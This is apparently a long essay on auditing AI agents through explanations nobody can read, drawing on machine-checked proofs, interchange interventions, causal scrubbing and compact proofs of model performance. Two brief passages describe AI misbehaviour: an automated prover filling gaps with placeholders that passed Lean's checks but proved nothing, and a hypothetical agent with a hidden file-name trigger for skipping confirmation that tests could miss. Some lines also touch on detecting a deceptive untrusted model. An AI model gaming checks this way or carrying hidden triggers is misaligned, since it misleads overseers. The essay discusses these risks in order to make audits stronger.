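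The weights fail the first test because they are as long as the model and take as much computation to run. A zip file of the weights would be shorter, but we would have to unpack it and run the whole model to get a prediction. The weights give the right answer under any change we make, but only because running them is doing the experiment rather than predicting its result. They also cannot be wrong about the model, unless they come from a different one.

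A lookup table lists prompts alongside the model's outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens, so a complete table would be vastly longer than the model. A table of a million chosen prompts is manageable, and looking up a row takes less compute than running a network, but the table contains nothing about any other prompt. We could not use even a complete table to predict what the agent would do if someone removed Z17, because it has no entries for anything inside the network. A complete table would be behaviourally faithful but have no explanatory faithfulness. Its rows could be wrong only if they were copied incorrectly.

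Now suppose that a program finds 40 directions in the network's middle layer, Z1 to Z40, along with a formula that uses one weight for each ordered pair of them to calculate how likely the agent is to ask for confirmation. Nobody can label any of the directions. At 65,536 bits per direction and 16 bits per weight, the account takes

40 × 65,536 + 40 × 40 × 16 = 2,647,040 bits,

or about 330 kilobytes. Since it starts from activations in the middle of the network, someone still has to run the first half to use it. The fair comparison is therefore with the second half, which takes about 56 billion bits. The account is roughly 21,000 times shorter.

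A probe that predicted requests for confirmation from a single direction would be even shorter than the formula, so length cannot be the only test. Unlike the probe, the formula describes how the variables combine, so it makes predictions about cases that nobody has run. It might imply that setting Z17 to zero and doubling Z23 would cut the share of tasks in which the agent asks from 30% to 8%. Researchers could make both changes and measure the share. If it only fell to 25%, they would know the account was wrong, even if they didn't know what either variable means.

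An account can also become impossible to refute if it includes a term for everything it gets wrong. The sparse autoencoder's equation has such a term, e, for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. With e included, the equation holds for any set of features, even random ones. The 40 directions pass the third test only if whoever produced them states in advance how large the errors may be.

On the ontic view, an accurate account that passes these tests is an explanation. Someone who holds the epistemic view would call it a useful instrument but not yet an explanation. An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, because the auditor's job is to find out whether a developer's claim is true. Since 1976, mathematicians have had to decide whether they can know something is true from an argument nobody can read.

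### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour the regions of any map so that no two neighbours match. It had been an open problem for 124 years when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it. In outline, their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a particular list.
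3. If a map that needs five colours contains an arrangement from the list, there is a smaller map that also needs five colours.
4. This contradicts step 1, so no map needs five colours.

The list contained well over a thousand arrangements. Checking step 3 for all of them took a computer more than a thousand hours, and nobody could have repeated the work by hand. Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the developments leading to the proof were rather dismayed by it.

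The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. With the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had to trust a computer as scientists trust an instrument. Accepting the theorem therefore meant changing what counts as a proof to include the kind of evidence that experiments provide. Philosophers argued about this for decades. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and conclude that some of the alleged problems can be dissolved. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, found that the subject was still controversial 25 years after the proof.

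Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to tell whether it is correct, but that a proof they cannot survey may still be a proof. Teller's position is close to the ontic view of explanation, and Tymoczko's is close to the epistemic view. If Teller is right, any reliable way of checking a proof can replace surveying it. Mathematicians later checked the proof of the four-colour theorem by writing out the whole argument in Coq, a proof-checking language like Lean. They still have to trust a program, but it is a general-purpose checker that many people use and examine, rather than code written for one proof.

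### Proofs that are correct but not yet understood

Machine-checked proofs are now much more common, and AI systems write many of them. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus and for how long. OpenAI put the proof into Lean the next day, so mathematicians could know that the conjecture was true before any of them had absorbed the argument. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced this result and two others, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them.

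Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, proved a theorem in 2016 about how quickly players' chances of winning fall when they play many copies of a quantum game at once, but could not prove the strongest version. OpenAI's models proved that version in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, and guesses that checking the calculations might take an afternoon. But Yuen does not know why anyone would have tried this approach, what broader theory it belongs to, or what else the techniques could prove, and says the Lean proof provides no understanding.

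De Regt's test requires something similar, since a person who understood the proof would have some idea where else its methods would work. Mathematicians without this understanding can still rely on the theorem, but they will find it harder to extend the methods or to see where they would fail. An auditor with an unreadable account of an agent would be in the same position, able to rely on what had been checked but with little sense of how the agent might behave in other cases.

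### What people still have to read

Mathematicians can accept a proof without reading it because they can read the statement it proves and the program that checks it.

A proof assistant's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each step, can be very small. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, builds a teaching kernel whose whole trusted checker is 234 lines long. Lean's kernel is larger, so it helps to have several kernels written by different people. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean, which runs 20 to 50% slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false proof would pass both checkers only if each had a mistake that let it through.

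The statement is harder to deal with, because no checker can tell what somebody meant to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction and gives a procedure for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, a category in which it includes AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing the theorem and its definitions, and leaves the proof blank.
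2. The other party submits a file containing the proof.
3. A program called comparator confirms that the theorem and all its definitions are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several kernels accept it.

The submitted proof can be arbitrarily long and strange, but someone has to read the first file to make sure it is correct.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to translate into Lean the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points one unit apart. One team gave the task to an automated system. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, so the system used placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming the two deepest results that the argument needed. Those assumptions are visible in the theorem's statement, but someone who knew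 only that Lean had accepted the file would not know about them.

A formal statement can also be weaker than the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve a certain family of logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compared the manuscript with the documentation of the Lean version. Both give a running time of about 2 raised to an exponent, which is proportional to n(log log n)/√(log n) in the manuscript and to the larger n(log log n)²/√(log n) in the Lean version. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either result is enough to disprove the hypothesis, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

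Reading statements takes far less work than reading proofs. For an earlier group of ten OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Even so, checking can fall behind the release of new results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at 372 results four days after OpenAI released them. About 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

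An audit of an unreadable explanation needs a claim that people can read and a checking procedure that they can inspect. Suppose a developer proves that whenever the variable Z17 exceeds 4, Z23 exceeds 2. This is precise and may well be true, but an auditor can't tell whether it matters. A better claim would be that the agent deletes a file without asking in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks generated by a published program. The auditor can understand this claim because it is about tasks, files and questions. The argument for it can use Z17 and the other 39 variables, as long as the checking procedure can verify it.

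### Why nobody can prove that a model is safe

The comparison with mathematics fails when we try to write the first file, because there is no agreed formal statement of "the model is safe". Mathematicians agree on what a map is and what it means to colour one, so they can state the four-colour theorem formally and recognise it when they see it.

Even a much narrower claim, such as "the agent never deletes a file without asking", is hard to define precisely. Overwriting a file with blanks does as much damage as deleting it, and a question on the ninth page of a report hardly counts as asking, because the user may overlook it. If the definition of "delete" left out overwriting, a developer could validly prove the claim for an agent that destroys people's files. Park recommends that AI systems state their most important claims in a form that machines can check, but warns that a valid proof may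 still rest on false premises or correctly answer a badly specified question.

The claim also has to specify which system and which inputs it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that models may think but only systems behave. An agent consists of a network, its instructions, its software tools and sometimes other models, and a theorem about the network's weights doesn't cover the other parts unless its statement describes them too. The four-colour theorem covers every map, but a claim about every text that anyone could give an agent would probably be false. A claim about texts from a particular source would not protect a user who typed something else.

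Researchers have already proved some narrower claims, such as minimum levels of accuracy for small networks. But someone has to judge whether a set of such claims shows that a model is safe, and to do that they must be able to read the claims.

### What does a company owe a rejected customer?

An auditor may be satisfied with a readable claim and a reliable way to check it. But someone rejected by an automated system usually wants to know why, and EU law may entitle them to an explanation.

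A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. EU data protection law gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive more, including the mathematical formula and the value it assigned to her for each factor.

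In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, however complex the calculation. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest decisions of this kind and cannot do so effectively if they do not understand the reasons.

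The ruling applies to significant decisions about people that computers make on their own, not to audits of models in general. For those decisions, it requires more than either view of explanation would alone. As the epistemic view would suggest, a true formula that CK could not follow would not satisfy the Court. But the explanation must also describe what the company actually did. CK had already received a short, readable explanation, and the court in Vienna saw clear signs that it did not match the facts.

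A company whose scoring system nobody can read might still be able to comply, because the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a score depends on 40 unnamed variables, and a customer scored 48 when she needed 50. A program could try changes to her data and find that she would have scored 51 if the company's records had shown two more years at her address. She could then reply that she has lived there longer and the records are wrong. Someone could check the company's answer just by rerunning the system with the earlier move-in date.

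However, many other changes might also have raised her score above 50, and the company would choose which one to mention. It might report the one about her address and leave out that she would also have passed if she had been a man. A customer cannot discover this from the explanation. A regulator or a court might, because the ruling requires a company that claims trade secrecy to show them the protected information. But the Court gave them this access to let them decide how much the customer may see, and did not ask them to look for reasons the company had left out.

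## Can experiments test an explanation whose parts have no names?

Researchers can test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This works whether or not the changed part has a name. But a wrong explanation can pass the test, especially if the rules for matching it to the network are loose.

### Swapping a number inside an adder

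Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. To find out whether the network does the same, researchers pick a location L where it might keep the sum of the first two. They then carry out an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, such as (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
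2. Run it on another input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at L.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the activation at L with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the expected one. If L holds the sum of the first two digits, the network should now give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would be encouraging, but it would not show which two digits the network had added. If L held the sum of the last two, the output would be 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. A better second input is (8, 1, 5), because each hypothesis then leads to a different output:

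| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| The first digit | 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the first two digits | (8 + 1) + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two digits | 1 + (1 + 5) = 7 |
| The sum of the first and third digits | (8 + 5) + 2 = 15 |
| The sum of all three digits | 8 + 1 + 5 = 14 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs to try. If the network gives the expected output for every pair and passes a similar test for the third digit, Geiger and colleagues conclude that it follows the proposed algorithm.

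*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that perfect agreement is rare in practice. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This accuracy has to be compared with the score expected by chance. In the adder, a location that the network ignores would still score 6.7%, because the first two digits of two random inputs have the same sum 6.7% of the time. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%.

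Researchers can use the score to follow a computation through a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) did this with a small GPT-2 model trained to add three numbers. At each layer, the paper scored the hypotheses that the model had not yet added anything, had added a particular pair, or had added all three.

### The same test with Z17

None of the four steps depends on the phrase "the sum of the first two digits". The test needs a location, a recorded activation and a rule that gives the expected output, and a program can supply the rule.

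For example, researchers can test the account of the agent that consists of 40 unnamed directions and a formula. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation in 10% of its attempts at task A, and the variable Z17 is much higher on task B. According to the formula, changing only Z17 on task A to its value from task B should raise the rate to 22%. Researchers can make that change, run task A 400 times and count how often the agent asks for confirmation. The measured rate would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, so a result of 10% would show that the formula was wrong.

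The lack of a name makes the test harder to design. We understood the rival hypotheses, so we could see that (4, 5, 6) was a poor input. For Z17, a program would have to search for pairs of tasks on which rival formulas disagree.

The test also covers less than the adder test does. The hypothesis about the adder gives the value at L for any input, because anyone can add the first two digits. The account of the agent starts from activations in the middle of the network, so swapping Z17 tests what Z17 does but not what makes it high. Testing that would require another program that predicts Z17 from the text.

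### Causal abstraction

The relation between the adder and the simple algorithm is an example of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It relies on two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

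τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

In the adder, τ maps the activation at L to the sum, and ω translates "put this activation at L" into "set the sum to 9". We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that the relation is only as strong as the set of interventions for which it holds. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that the equation also does not specify where the network represents each variable. Researchers usually specify this by assigning each variable a separate part of the network.

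That part could be a group of neurons, but features are often directions that involve many neurons. *Finding Alignments* therefore rotates the activation so that the chosen directions line up with its entries, swaps those entries, and rotates the activation back. A computer can search for the rotation that best matches the algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of search to study how a Llama model does arithmetic.

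### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as expected. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, instead makes swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, and makes as many at once as the hypothesis allows.

When the adder runs on (1, 2, 3), for example, L can take its activation from (3, 0, 7), because the first two digits of each input add up to 3. The location for the third digit can take its activation from (9, 4, 3). Everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis can take its activation from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output will still be 6.

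The researchers score a hypothesis by the share of performance it recovers, similar to the recovered loss reported for sparse autoencoders. The share is 100% if the swaps leave the network's loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to the level produced by shuffling the correct answers at random.

They tried this on a small transformer that checks whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. They believed that two of its attention heads checked whether the sequence started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checked the nesting. When they specified how the first two heads got their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. It recovered 84% when they specified this only for the third head, and 72% when they specified it for all three. The hypothesis was roughly right but wrong in some details.

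The second test used a small language model that continues repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" it predicts "B". A simple account of how the model does this recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86%.

As with autoencoders, the loss can remain far above normal even when the percentage recovered is high. The bracket network's normal loss was 0.0003. If the loss with shuffled answers were 1, recovering 88% would leave a loss of about 0.12, or 400 times the normal loss.

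Causal scrubbing also cannot show which of two features the network uses if they always occur together in the data. Nor can it test a swap unless the data contain another input with the right property.

Some of the uses Redwood Research had in mind did not require anyone to understand the explanations. For example, a program might compare explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions, and detect from the structure of the explanations alone that the untrusted model is being deceptive.

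Causal scrubbing did not catch on widely. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that his team gave up interpretability research partly because of the poor scores. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models. Shlegeris's complaint seems to be about explanations that people can fully understand. A program could write much more detailed ones, and causal scrubbing could score those too.

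### When every algorithm fits

All these tests rely on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. A rotation is a fairly simple mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, the test tells us almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

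- Its possible inputs could all appear on one numbered list.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- It solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that untrained transformers almost always meet the second condition, if we ignore the limited precision of real computers. They accept that the third can fail in some networks.

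To see why the result holds, suppose an adder has memorised all 1,000 answers and never adds anything. Each input still produces a different activation, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation and compute 1 + 2 = 3 itself. After we swap in a sum of 9, the mapping has to turn "sum 9, third digit 3" back into an activation, and it can produce one that makes the adder answer 12. The adder passes every test even though the mapping has done all the addition.

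The theorem shows that such a mapping exists but does not guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn mappings in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one did. When the mappings were rotations, interchange accuracy for algorithms that first compare the objects in a pair fell sharply at the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network no longer represented those comparisons there. With more complex mappings, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. It also exceeded 80% for networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they cannot do the task.

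The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people, one of whom gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Only the two largest models learned to do this. But Sutter and colleagues could match the proposed algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

One exception was an algorithm that copied the first object and then worked out the answer in a single step. It scored about 50% in the small network with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were not powerful enough, because the activations did seem to contain the information.

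### Restricting the mapping

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a similar problem, arguing that if we define computation too loosely, we can say that a physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument. They are willing to accept that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets us control its output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and that a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

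Sutter and colleagues' own results support this demand. When they trained a mapping on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with other names, accuracy was low. But Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard the mappings were to learn. In the small network, complex mappings were hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms.

Another response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most complex mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations therefore seem to measure something about the trained model, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this conclusion formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

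A rule that allowed only rotations could also miss real causal variables if a model stores them non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that does this, but researchers have found small networks that do. If models do have distinctions that people lack, we have no particular reason to expect all of them to be linear.

The problem is worse for unreadable explanations. Someone inspecting the mapping for the memorised adder might notice that it was doing addition, but nobody would notice if an unreadable mapping were doing the computation attributed to an unreadable algorithm. An auditor should therefore include the mapping when measuring whether the explanation is shorter than the model, and require the developer to finalise the mapping before seeing the test inputs. The auditor could also repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights.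 If that search scored about as high, the original score would not be evidence about what the trained network had learned.

### Idle features and misleading swaps

Like neurons, the features of sparse autoencoders can have accurate labels and still not have the effects their labels suggest. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages and trained sparse autoencoders on the transformers' activations. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so a plus sign, for example, had to be followed by two more expressions. The researchers found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed to finish the sequence.

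If the transformer used this feature to keep count, changing it should have made the transformer stop too early or too late. The researchers set the feature to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. In all four sequences they report, the transformer still wrote the correct number of expressions, which ranged from one to eight. In a model of simple English, changing a feature that was active only on adjectives also had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the model wrote.

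The transformers may have kept the same information elsewhere, so these results do not show that they ignored the count or the part of speech.

A causal effect can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a direction can change a network's output in exactly the expected way even if the network does not normally use that direction. A small example shows how. Suppose that an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and that the output is

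output = r + 2h₂,

where r comes from another part of the network. There are two inputs:

- On input A, r = 1 and the activation is (1, 0), so the output is 1.
- On input B, r = −1 and the activation is (−1, 0), so the output is −1.

The first entry distinguishes A from B but does not affect the output. The second entry does affect the output, but it is always zero. Suppose a researcher takes the diagonal direction, which weights both entries equally, and replaces A's value along it with B's. A's activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which is B's answer.

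The swap has switched on a normally dormant pathway, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to tell A from B. Swapping each entry separately would reveal the mistake, because neither swap changes the output. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such swaps, but they ask for additional evidence that the network uses the direction. Wu and colleagues dispute their arguments in a published reply.

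### A search for variables without names

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to look for xeno-representations that takes several of these problems into account. It has four main steps:

1. Find a structure in the network, such as a direction, that researchers can locate again across different prompts and datasets.
2. Change it and measure the effect on some outcome, compared with matched controls.
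3. Confirm the effect on new data, using a procedure fixed in advance.
4. Try to label the structure, and see whether the labels keep changing or failing while the structure and its effects stay the same.

The controls matter because almost any large disturbance might make an agent behave oddly. If adding Z17 makes an agent ask for confirmation more often, researchers should check that adding a random direction of the same size does not. They should also check that the agent still writes fluently. Removing Z17 also needs care, because setting a variable to zero does not always remove it.

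The outcome must be precise but does not have to be meaningful. It could be how often the agent asks for confirmation, or whether the first and fifteenth words of its reply both contain the letter "a".

The third step guards against chance findings. Suppose researchers test 10,000 features against 20 outcomes, and count an effect as real if it would occur by chance only once in 1,000 tests. Even if no feature had any effect, they would expect about 200 false discoveries. If they tested those 200 again on new data with the same threshold, they would expect only 0.2 to pass.

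To measure the strength of the evidence, Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor:

probability of the results if Z17 has a specific effect ÷ probability of the results if only general disturbance is at work.

Values above 1 favour a specific effect.

This is a proposal, which Pierucci and colleagues call an abstract framework and illustrate with hypothetical cases. Schut and colleagues' chess study came close in one respect, because it extracted directions from AlphaZero before anyone knew what they meant. But it then kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples, whether or not people could label them.

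The last step is the weakest. Suppose we add a direction for "the text is in French" to one for "the text mentions money". The sum could be easy to find again and have effects that random directions lack, but a labeller would struggle to find one description for all its passages, even though people understand both halves. Z17 might be such a mixture.

Pierucci and colleagues say it would also help if independent methods found a related structure. A second method would be unlikely to produce the same arbitrary mixture. Researchers could also try to split Z17 into parts and test whether the parts, changed separately, account for everything Z17 does.

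### What a passed test can miss

If Z17 passed all these tests, an auditor would have good evidence that it affects the agent as the developer described, but would not know whether the developer had left something out.

For example, the agent might have a second mechanism, separate from the 40 variables, that makes it skip confirmation when a file name contains a certain word. Swapping Z17 would not reveal this mechanism. Causal scrubbing might, because it replaces everything the explanation leaves out, but only if some test tasks include such a file name. If one task in 10,000 includes one, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such task. Even if the sample contained one, it would hardly affect an average over 1,000 tasks.

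An explanation can score better because it leaves something out. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule when it does not apply. On data where the rule always applies, the suppressing components only make the model worse, so an explanation that ignores them will seem to account for more of the model's performance than it does. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever this would change the score most, which would give whoever produces the explanation a reason to mention every mechanism that matters. The adversary would still be limited to the available data, and only an argument that covered every possible input could rule out a rare exception.

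## Can a proof check an explanation that nobody reads?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every input in a set, including the rare ones. Researchers have proved useful guarantees for very small networks, but not yet for a whole language model.

### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed turning an explanation of how a network works into a proof that the network is accurate. The theorem has the form

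accuracy over all inputs ≥ b,

and its proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates the number b. The second is a mathematical argument that the program never gives a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network.

They judge the explanation behind the program by how close b is to the true accuracy and by how many operations the program needs. The time spent finding the explanation does not count.

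Both measures are necessary. If an input has k positions and each can hold any of v tokens, there are v^k inputs. A program that runs the network on all of them finds the exact accuracy without using any explanation, but each extra position multiplies the work by v. With v = 64 and k = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which a computer can process in a minute or two. With k = 20, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶. At the other extreme, a program can ignore the weights and give 0% as the lower bound on accuracy for every network, which is always valid but useless.

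There are also compromises that need no understanding. Jason Gross points out in *40*, an interview by Filan (2025), that a program can test a network on half the inputs and, if the network gets them all right, guarantee at least 50% accuracy. A good explanation should give a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no perceptron, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

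They wrote 102 versions of the proof, using different amounts of this explanation. One version relies on a theorem about sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the input (3, 17, 42, 9), where 42 is the largest number and 9 is the last. If the network is right on every sequence that keeps 42 as the largest and 9 as the last, and fills the other places with copies of 42, 9, and either 3 or 17, then it is also right on this input. Roughly speaking, a mixture of distracting numbers cannot mislead the network more than copies of the most distracting one. The program therefore has to consider at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. The computation required grows with the cube of v, so the paper calls this version the cubic proof.

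The table shows the average guarantee for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, which considers pairs of numbers instead of triples | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Ignore the network | almost none | 0% |

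The cubic proof needs 34 million operations. Without an explanation, someone could use that much computation to run only about four of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof's advantage grows with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes. Running every input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

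Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding each proof uses by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. Without any explanation, they would have to look up 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tended to use more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

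### Small errors that add up

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true. It implies that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. In the networks' attention scores, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, so the approximation is very good.

A program can confirm this by multiplying several matrices. To save work, the shortest proofs simplify each matrix separately and assume that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the approach in its simplest form guaranteed essentially nothing.

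Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. But unless someone can prove that the signs are unrelated, the proof has to allow for them all being the same, which gives a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 2 before these terms are added, the network will almost certainly still choose it, but the proof will fail.

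### Addition on a clock

The networks in this experiment had no perceptrons, which are harder to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that do have one. These networks add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the perceptron and what comes out, but they had to run every input to confirm what happened in between.

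Yip and colleagues found that the perceptron approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, as in a school lesson on integration. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the total area is proportional to

cos(2πm(a + b − c) ÷ 59),

where m is one of a few whole numbers that the network uses. The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation let them bound the perceptron's error for all inputs at once, using computation proportional to its number of parameters. In the network they studied most closely, the true error was 3 to 5% of the size of the area, and the proven limit was 48 to 70%. Any limit below 100% is informative, so the explanation passed, but the limit was far above the true error. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to account for this efficiently.

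### Choosing between explanations

A proof attempt can also help choose between readable explanations of the same network. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and researchers have trained networks to work out the result of doing one rearrangement after another. One team concluded that the networks turn rearrangements into matrices and multiply them. Another concluded that each neuron tests whether the answer is in a particular set, such as the rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place.

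Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third explanation. The network stores a set of points that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves, and it has at least one neuron for each pair of points. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one specifies how the neurons work together. To test an explanation, their program does the following:

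1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how strongly the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. It calculates how much the real network could differ from the idealised one.
4. It counts the inputs for which the preference is larger than the difference.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 above any other answer, and the real network's margin can differ from that by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the margin could differ by 6, the input does not count.

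Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The explanation based on families guaranteed 0% for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The program took about a third of the time needed to run every input. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did depart from the explanation. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of points.

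Interventions had been less informative. The paper that proposed the families explanation had tested it by changing parts of the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network they knew could not work that way, and the results were again consistent with the explanation. However, a guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation. The neurons do respond to families of rearrangements, and Wu and colleagues accept that a less pessimistic proof might have made better use of this.

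### An explanation that only a program reads

Wu and colleagues give their program the network's weights and an explanation written as a string of symbols. They require the program's guarantee to be valid for every possible string, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot raise it above the true value. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network.

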